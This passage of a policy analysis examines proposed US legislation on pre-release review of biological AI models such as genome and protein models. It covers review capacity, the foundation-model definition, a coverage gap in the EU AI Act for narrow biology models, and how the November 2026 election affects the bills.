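Short tests might clear 16 of the 20 biological models quickly, but the NSA would still need to complete 10 full reviews a month to keep up. Extending the bill to biological models without adding reviewers would mostly create paperwork. A better amendment would keep the release default for hosted models, because developers can withdraw them after release, but require developers to wait before posting open weights.

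Sixty days is also a short time for testing biological models. The 30-team test alone would take a month. With the extension, the NSA would have one more month to choose the task, prepare the teams and analyze the results, which it could do only if the teams were already on standby. Without the extension, it would have to rely on benchmarks and an audit of the training data.

Another question is whether the 30-day review period pauses when a developer sends incomplete material, as sometimes happens with chemical notices. If it didn't pause, a developer could gain from answering slowly. The simplest rule would be to start the 30 days only when the submission is complete, and to give the agency a week to point out anything missing.

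Gottheimer argued in a speech on November 17 that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His point is fair for cyberattacks and classified intelligence, but much of the scarce expertise in biology is in universities, health agencies and national laboratories. The NSA would have to borrow experts from them. The Energy Department runs some of those laboratories, so it would start with more of the expertise it needs.

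An academic group might also hesitate to give an unpublished model to an intelligence agency, especially if some of the group's members were foreign. A civilian body such as CAISI could receive the model files instead and pass them on only when its reviewers needed classified information.

Whether the university group would have to file depends on the definition of "foundation model." Biologists use the term for large genome and protein models that others adapt, so Commerce could include them in its regulations. It could also copy the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, which would exclude nearly all of them. Congress should settle this in the statute, at least by stating that the term includes models trained on sensitive biological data, and leave the exact figures to Commerce.

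The company's version would not be covered as long as only its own scientists used it, because the duty begins at release or deployment. If the company later sold access, the duty would apply only if the regulations treated its version as a substantial modification. A definition based on compute alone might exclude it, since the fine-tuning added only 0.5 percent to the compute used in the original training.

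### The same gap in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar gap for a different reason. Its strictest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the risks their developers must consider include helping people develop biological weapons. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level.

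However, a model must first be general-purpose, meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission said that a model will usually qualify if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The example model meets neither criterion, because its training used 8.4 × 10^22 operations and it generates only DNA. Training it for ten times as long would far exceed the compute threshold, but the model would still not meet the output criterion.

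The Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring and policing, does not include the design of proteins or genomes. The Act also excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. It would therefore probably not require a European counterpart of the university group to test its model for capabilities of concern.

REACH, the European chemicals law, requires data on a chemical even if its use is narrow, whereas the AI Act exempts a model from most duties because its use is narrow. That exemption makes sense for a model that transcribes speech, but in biology a narrow model may be more dangerous than a general one.

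Under the Act, the developer of a covered model notifies the Commission, evaluates the model itself and reduces the risks it finds. This is not an approval system like the FDA's. Extending these duties to biological models would give the EU a system between a chemical notice and voluntary testing. American lawmakers could regulate the release of open weights more strictly than this and still impose fewer duties on models that stay on their developers' servers.

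### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers heavily influenced their vote.

Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and could change the definitions when they do. Hawley, Blumenthal, Gottheimer and Lawler would have to start over in committees with new leaders.

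Democrats will choose those leaders and decide which bills get hearings. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Republicans who led the September negotiations will no longer control the Senate's agenda, though a bipartisan deal remains possible.

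The Democratic majority is too small to pass most bills alone, because overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes and Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 votes beyond the Democrats' own in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September, and WLRN reports that he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

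Congress has also not settled which committee would write a law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on December 1. One advantage of using the existing committees for biological models is that the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the American AI Security Act along with the Intelligence Committee, already oversees both drug approval and TSCA.

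Some work carried over from before the election. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican coauthor. According to Lau and colleagues, her changes include more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. These additions would have little effect on biological models unless she also changed the size thresholds. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

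States may act before the federal government does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and a state could write its own rule for biological models. A later federal law could override that rule. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, while Trahan's revision would override only those less strict than the federal law.
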